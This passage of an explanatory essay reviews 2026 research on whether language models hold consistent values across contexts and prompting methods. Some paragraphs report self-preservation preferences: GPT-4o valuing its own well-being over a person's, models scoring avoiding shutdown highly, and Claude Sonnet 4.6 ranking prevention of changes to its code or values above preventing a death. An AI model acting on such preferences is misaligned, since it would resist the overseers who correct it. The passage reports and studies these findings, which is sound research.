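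These results are compatible because a high correlation mostly reflects easy comparisons. Nearly every model prefers saving a life to receiving some money, for example. Models that agree on such comparisons can still disagree about options they value about equally, as Red and Green did about Finland and Costa Rica. A high correlation also doesn't limit how much models can differ over untested outcomes.

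Two models can have similar utility functions and still have conflicting goals. Some of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* concern the model itself, and GPT-4o appeared to value its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American. If two models both give a high score to "you avoid being shut down", their utility functions look alike, but each favours its own survival.

### Does a model have one set of values?

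All these comparisons assume that a model's values stay similar across tasks. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by repeating part of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes and five models. They asked the models to make the same choices with no context, and then as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The broad order of preferences hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own code or values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did not do so for any region when it had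 no context.

Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. So more capable models may resemble each other more on average while varying more from task to task. Two copies of one model could then make different trade-offs because they are doing different jobs. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the context changed the models' preferences or only their guesses about what the user wanted to read.

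The values a model expresses also depend on how it is asked. In an example from *STONIC* (2026), the model GLM-4.7 rated one response to a situation highest, chose a different one when comparing them in pairs, and emphasised still other values when it wrote its own. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the values that models reported on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with those they favoured in the dilemmas. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41, so a gap between stated and practised values doesn't show that an agent has no values.

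Similar problems could affect two agents that serve the same person. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of people's preferences and asked how much those people would pay for things. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be willing to pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers broke rules like this one, and no single utility function could reproduce those answers. Two copies of a model could therefore serve the same person faithfully but disagree about what that person wants, if one estimated prices for items and the other estimated prices for swaps.
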